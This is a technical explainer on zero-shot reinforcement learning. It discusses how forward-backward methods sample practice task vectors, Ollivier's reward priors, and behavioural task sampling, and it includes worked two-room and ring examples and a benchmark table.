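In the 2023 benchmark, Touati and colleagues drew half of the task vectors at random from a sphere of radius √d. For each of the others, they picked a random state s from the data and set z = B(s), the task vector for reaching s. The network scales B(s) to length √d, so these vectors lie on the same sphere, but they do not cover it evenly. Touati and colleagues note that other proportions may suit other algorithms. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) both use the same method and the same half-and-half split.

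A vector of d independent normal numbers with variance 1 has a length close to √d when d is large, so Gaussian sampling and spherical sampling are nearly the same. The size of the practice rewards follows in three steps, for a normalised B:

1. The practice reward in state s is B(s) · z.
2. Under either kind of sampling, z has mean 0 and E[z zᵀ] is the identity.
3. The practice reward in s therefore has mean 0 and variance B(s)ᵀ E[z zᵀ] B(s) = |B(s)|².

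This variance is the state's capacity share divided by ρ(s), so a state with a large capacity share for its amount of data also gets large practice rewards. In the example of two rooms with 99 and 1 per cent of the data, the variance is 1.01 in the large room and 100 in the small one. (The figures here for rooms and for the ring come from direct calculation, not from a published source.)

The agent's behaviour depends on which room has the higher reward. With B = (1, −0.10) in the large room and (1, 9.95) in the small one, the small room has the higher reward whenever the second entry of z is positive. Without goal sampling, this happens in half of the practice tasks, but with goal sampling it happens only when the goal lies in the small room, which is 1 per cent of the time. An even mix of the two sampling rules gives 25.5 per cent.

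Yet before any rescaling of z, both rules produce the same average squared reward in every state, because averaging (B(s) · B(g))² over random goals g also gives |B(s)|². Random directions give the small room a reward of around +10 or −10 in most tasks, while goal sampling gives it 100 in one task in a hundred and 0 in the rest. The average squared reward alone therefore does not determine how often the agent practises going there.

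With two rooms, any rule that draws z and −z equally often splits the tasks evenly between them, whatever the lengths of B. The lengths matter when there are more places. Suppose ten large regions each have 9.9 per cent of the data, a small one has 1 per cent, and each region has its own feature. Under Gaussian sampling, the small region has the highest reward in about 32 per cent of the practice tasks. If the rewards in all eleven regions had the same variance, the figure would be 9 per cent.

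If B is exactly normalised, fixing the length of B(s) at √d, as in the 2023 implementation, makes the variance equal to d in every state. But if B has this fixed length and gives the two rooms perpendicular directions, C is far from the identity, and the factor C⁻¹ magnifies the small room's feature. The practice rewards then have a variance of 0.51 in the large room and 5,000 in the small one, a greater difference than before.

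Sampling can also affect what B learns. FB is more likely to keep a feature for the small room if many of its policies go there and stay, and random directions produce far more such policies than random goals do. This only helps once B distinguishes the rooms, because if B has the same value in both, no z can make the agent prefer one.

### The best policy for an agent that knows only z

Ollivier (2025) makes the prior over rewards explicit in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*. The agent receives a reward r drawn from this prior, compresses it into z, and follows the policy π_z, which earns some value for r. The zero-shot loss is minus this value, averaged over the prior and over starting states.

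For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. All rewards with the same z share one policy, so its average value over those rewards is its value for their average. The best π_z is therefore the optimal policy for

r_z(s) = E[ r(s) | z ]

which is the average of all the rewards that the agent can't tell apart. This holds for any prior. Uncertainty about the reward does not make the best policy more cautious or more random, because the loss only counts average performance.

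White noise is the Gaussian-noise model of rewards described earlier, applied here to states. Under this model, the part of the reward inside the span is independent of the leftover. Knowing z fixes the part inside the span but gives no information about the leftover, which averages to zero, so r_z is exactly the projected reward. Ollivier concludes that successor features implicitly rely on a white-noise prior, because for given features, optimising the projected reward is the best an agent can do on average if rewards are white noise.

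If B is normalised, white-noise rewards produce Gaussian task vectors with identity covariance. Sampling z from that distribution therefore makes the agent practise each task as often as it would occur under white-noise rewards.

A different prior can call for a different policy even when z is the same. On the ring with two features, goals in states 0 and 4 have the same task vector as a single goal in state 2, and under white noise, walking to state 2 is the right policy. If every task instead had exactly two goals worth 1 each, the direction of z would give the midpoint between the goals and its length would give their distance apart. Together these would identify both goals, unless the goals were opposite each other. An agent trained for this prior would go to the nearer goal, earning 19.00 instead of 0.95 when it starts in state 5. The 2023 networks could not do this, because they rescale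 every z to length √d before using it.

Goal sampling in FB trains the networks more often at z = B(g), but their target there is still the optimal policy for the projected reward, so it does not adapt the policy to a prior in the way described above. Changing the target requires training on the actual goal reward at that z.

### A prior that makes smooth rewards likelier

White noise makes a reward that jumps at every step as likely as one that changes slowly. The Dirichlet prior instead has a density proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/2), with

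‖r‖² = E[ (r(s) − r(s₁))² ] + α E_ρ[ r(s)² ]

where s₁ is the state after s in the data and α is a small positive number. Rewards that change sharply between successive states become unlikely. The α term is there because the other term is zero for constant rewards.

For the random walker on the ring, with α = 0.1, the variance of the weight is 4.27 on a wave with one peak and 0.48 on the alternating pattern. Under white noise, both variances are 1. An agent with both kinds of feature would therefore practise mainly on slow rewards.

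The agent also computes z differently under the Dirichlet prior. Ordinary regression matches the reward's level in each state, while the Dirichlet version also matches how the reward changes from one state to the next. Ollivier proves that, with this regression, the average reward for a given z is again a weighted sum of the features with weights z, so the rest of the method stays the same. On the ring, waves are uncorrelated under both measures, so only the practice tasks change. For most other features, the fitted reward changes too.

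But a user then has to supply rewards for pairs of successive states. For a goal, the agent would also need the features of the state that follows the goal, which are usually unavailable. If the agent keeps the ordinary regression while rewards follow the Dirichlet prior, finding the average reward for each z becomes much harder.

### Can a prior over rewards choose the features?

The white-noise argument for projection takes the features as given. It also holds for any other Gaussian prior under which the part of the reward inside the features' span is independent of the rest. Ollivier objects that this wider condition can't be used to choose features, because it depends on them. A prior that meets it for one set of features may not meet it for another, so there would be no fixed population of rewards on which to compare the two sets.

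White noise itself escapes the objection, because its definition doesn't mention the features. For white noise, minimising the loss over both features and policies means maximising

E_z[ Σ_s d_z(s) φ(s) · z ] / (1 − γ)

where d_z(s) is the share of its discounted time that π_z spends in s, and z is Gaussian with covariance E_ρ[φ φᵀ]⁻¹. Training alternates between two steps. It improves π_z for the reward φ(s) · z, and then raises φ(s) · z in the states that π_z visits. The covariance stops the features from gaining anything by simply growing.

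Ollivier found that VISR, a 2019 method that Hansen and colleagues designed to produce diverse behaviour, does almost the same thing. It differs only in how it scales φ and z. The features of its successor, APS, did badly in the 2023 benchmark. APS estimates diversity differently, so its scores do not refute the theory, but a method that is nearly optimal for white noise may still do badly at walking or reaching goals.

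One reason may be that the best features for white noise can be extremely narrow. With a single feature, a discount factor close to 1, and an agent that can go anywhere and stay there, the optimal feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero elsewhere. The agent compares the rewards in those two states and goes to the better one. Ollivier shows that this holds for every Gaussian prior, including the Dirichlet one, and that the choice of prior only affects which two states the feature uses.

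On the 12-state ring, using the cosine and sine as the two features lets the agent collect an average of 1.75 per step from white-noise rewards once it has arrived at its destination. Two features that compare only states 0, 4 and 8 raise this to 2.93, because they distinguish the rewards in those three states well enough for the agent to pick the best. But with these features, a single reward in any of the other nine states gives a task vector of zero, so the agent can reach only 3 of the 12 goals, compared with all 12 using the cosine and sine.

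In Ollivier's paper on the best successor features, white-noise and single-goal rewards favour the same features when the agent stays close to a reference policy. Without that restriction, the two kinds of reward can favour very different features.

Ollivier suggests mixing priors by switching at random between training steps for dense Gaussian rewards and steps for one or more scattered goals. On the goal steps, the policy trains on the goals themselves rather than their projection. Ollivier also suggests penalising variation in performance between rewards, which discourages an agent from concentrating entirely on a few states. The paper gives algorithms for the mixture but no experiments, and leaves open how far mixing would prevent narrow features.

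### Practising on observed behaviour

Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, draw practice tasks from what the dataset shows the agent doing. The method has four steps:

1. Learn the features φ and then keep them fixed.
2. Pick 10,000 stretches of random length from the recorded paths. For each, add up the discounted features along the stretch and scale the sum to length 1.
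3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to these vectors.
4. Train the policy on task vectors drawn from the mixture instead of uniformly from the sphere.

The vector from a stretch of recorded behaviour gives that stretch a higher return than any other vector of length 1. The behaviour is therefore well rewarded on the task, but not necessarily optimal. A stretch of a single state gives φ(s) up to scale, so goal sampling is a special case when the features are normalised.

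The motivation is that random directions may barely distinguish one policy from another. Bendib and colleagues prove that, for random z of length 1, the variance of returns between policies is on average the total variance of the policies' discounted features divided by d. They argue that the variance of returns therefore tends to zero as d grows. But this depends on z having length 1. With the usual length of √d, the variance is d times as large, which cancels the division by d. Their measurements of the decline also divide by d.

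A weaker version of the argument still holds. If achievable behaviours differ in only 10 directions, on average 20 per cent of a random z's squared length affects the ranking of policies when d = 50, and 1 per cent when d = 1,000. The policy network has to learn to respond to that part of z and ignore the rest.

Bendib and colleagues tested seven sources of features, including FB, on Cheetah, Walker and the four-legged robot, using RND data, 50 features and five random seeds. They report that behavioural sampling did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about the same in two, although seven sources on three robots would make 21 comparisons. The average gain was 20 per cent. When they raised the number of features, d, to 750 or 1,000, agents trained with uniform sampling failed almost completely on Cheetah and Walker, while the performance of those trained with behavioural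 sampling stayed fairly stable.

A separate test compared ways of drawing the tasks:

| Source of practice tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the sphere | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recorded paths | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of paths | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Averaged over the robots, using stretches directly gives just under half of the total gain. The rest comes from the fitted mixture, which also produces tasks between those in the data. Whole paths work badly on the four-legged robot. Bendib and colleagues say this is because a robot that falls and can't recover spends most of its path on the ground, so the resulting task rewards lying there.

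The main comparison is with purely uniform sampling. The usual FB recipe already draws half of its practice tasks from states in the data, so the 20 per cent may overstate the gain over that recipe. For FB, the researchers trained B first and then trained a new policy on its features, so their results measure how well the policy learns, not how the sampling rule affects B.

### Does this narrow what the agent can do well?

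The features stay fixed, so their span does not change, but the policy may get enough practice on fewer of the rewards in it.

In the two-room example, a stretch gives a vector that favours the small room if the agent spends more than 1 per cent of the stretch's discounted time there. Only 1 to 2 per cent of stretches give such a vector under the example's reference policy, whereas half of the tasks favour the small room when directions are random. The agent therefore gets little practice at going there, even though B has a feature for the small room, unless the fitted mixture spreads far beyond the data. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour which is feasible but rare in the data may be underrepresented.

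Penalties are a less obvious gap in the agent's practice. Each vector from a stretch is a sum of state features with positive weights, so it rewards the places the agent visited. A penalty in one state is equivalent to an equal reward in all the others, since adding a constant to every reward does not affect the choice of actions. But to produce that task, the agent would have to divide its time evenly among all the other states, which it rarely does in a short stretch.

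The benchmark could not reveal either gap because none of its test tasks involved rare places or penalties. The tasks were standing, walking, running, jumping and flipping, and Bendib and colleagues point out that such tasks resemble behaviour likely to be in the data. When they mixed uniform tasks back in, scores generally fell, most clearly on Cheetah and Walker. This shows that random directions are poor practice for ordinary movement, but whether they help with rare places or penalties remains untested.

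If they do help, correcting the balance would take fairly little training. The features are already fixed, so a designer could retrain only the policy on a broader mix of task vectors, provided that the data contain the behaviour the policy needs to learn.
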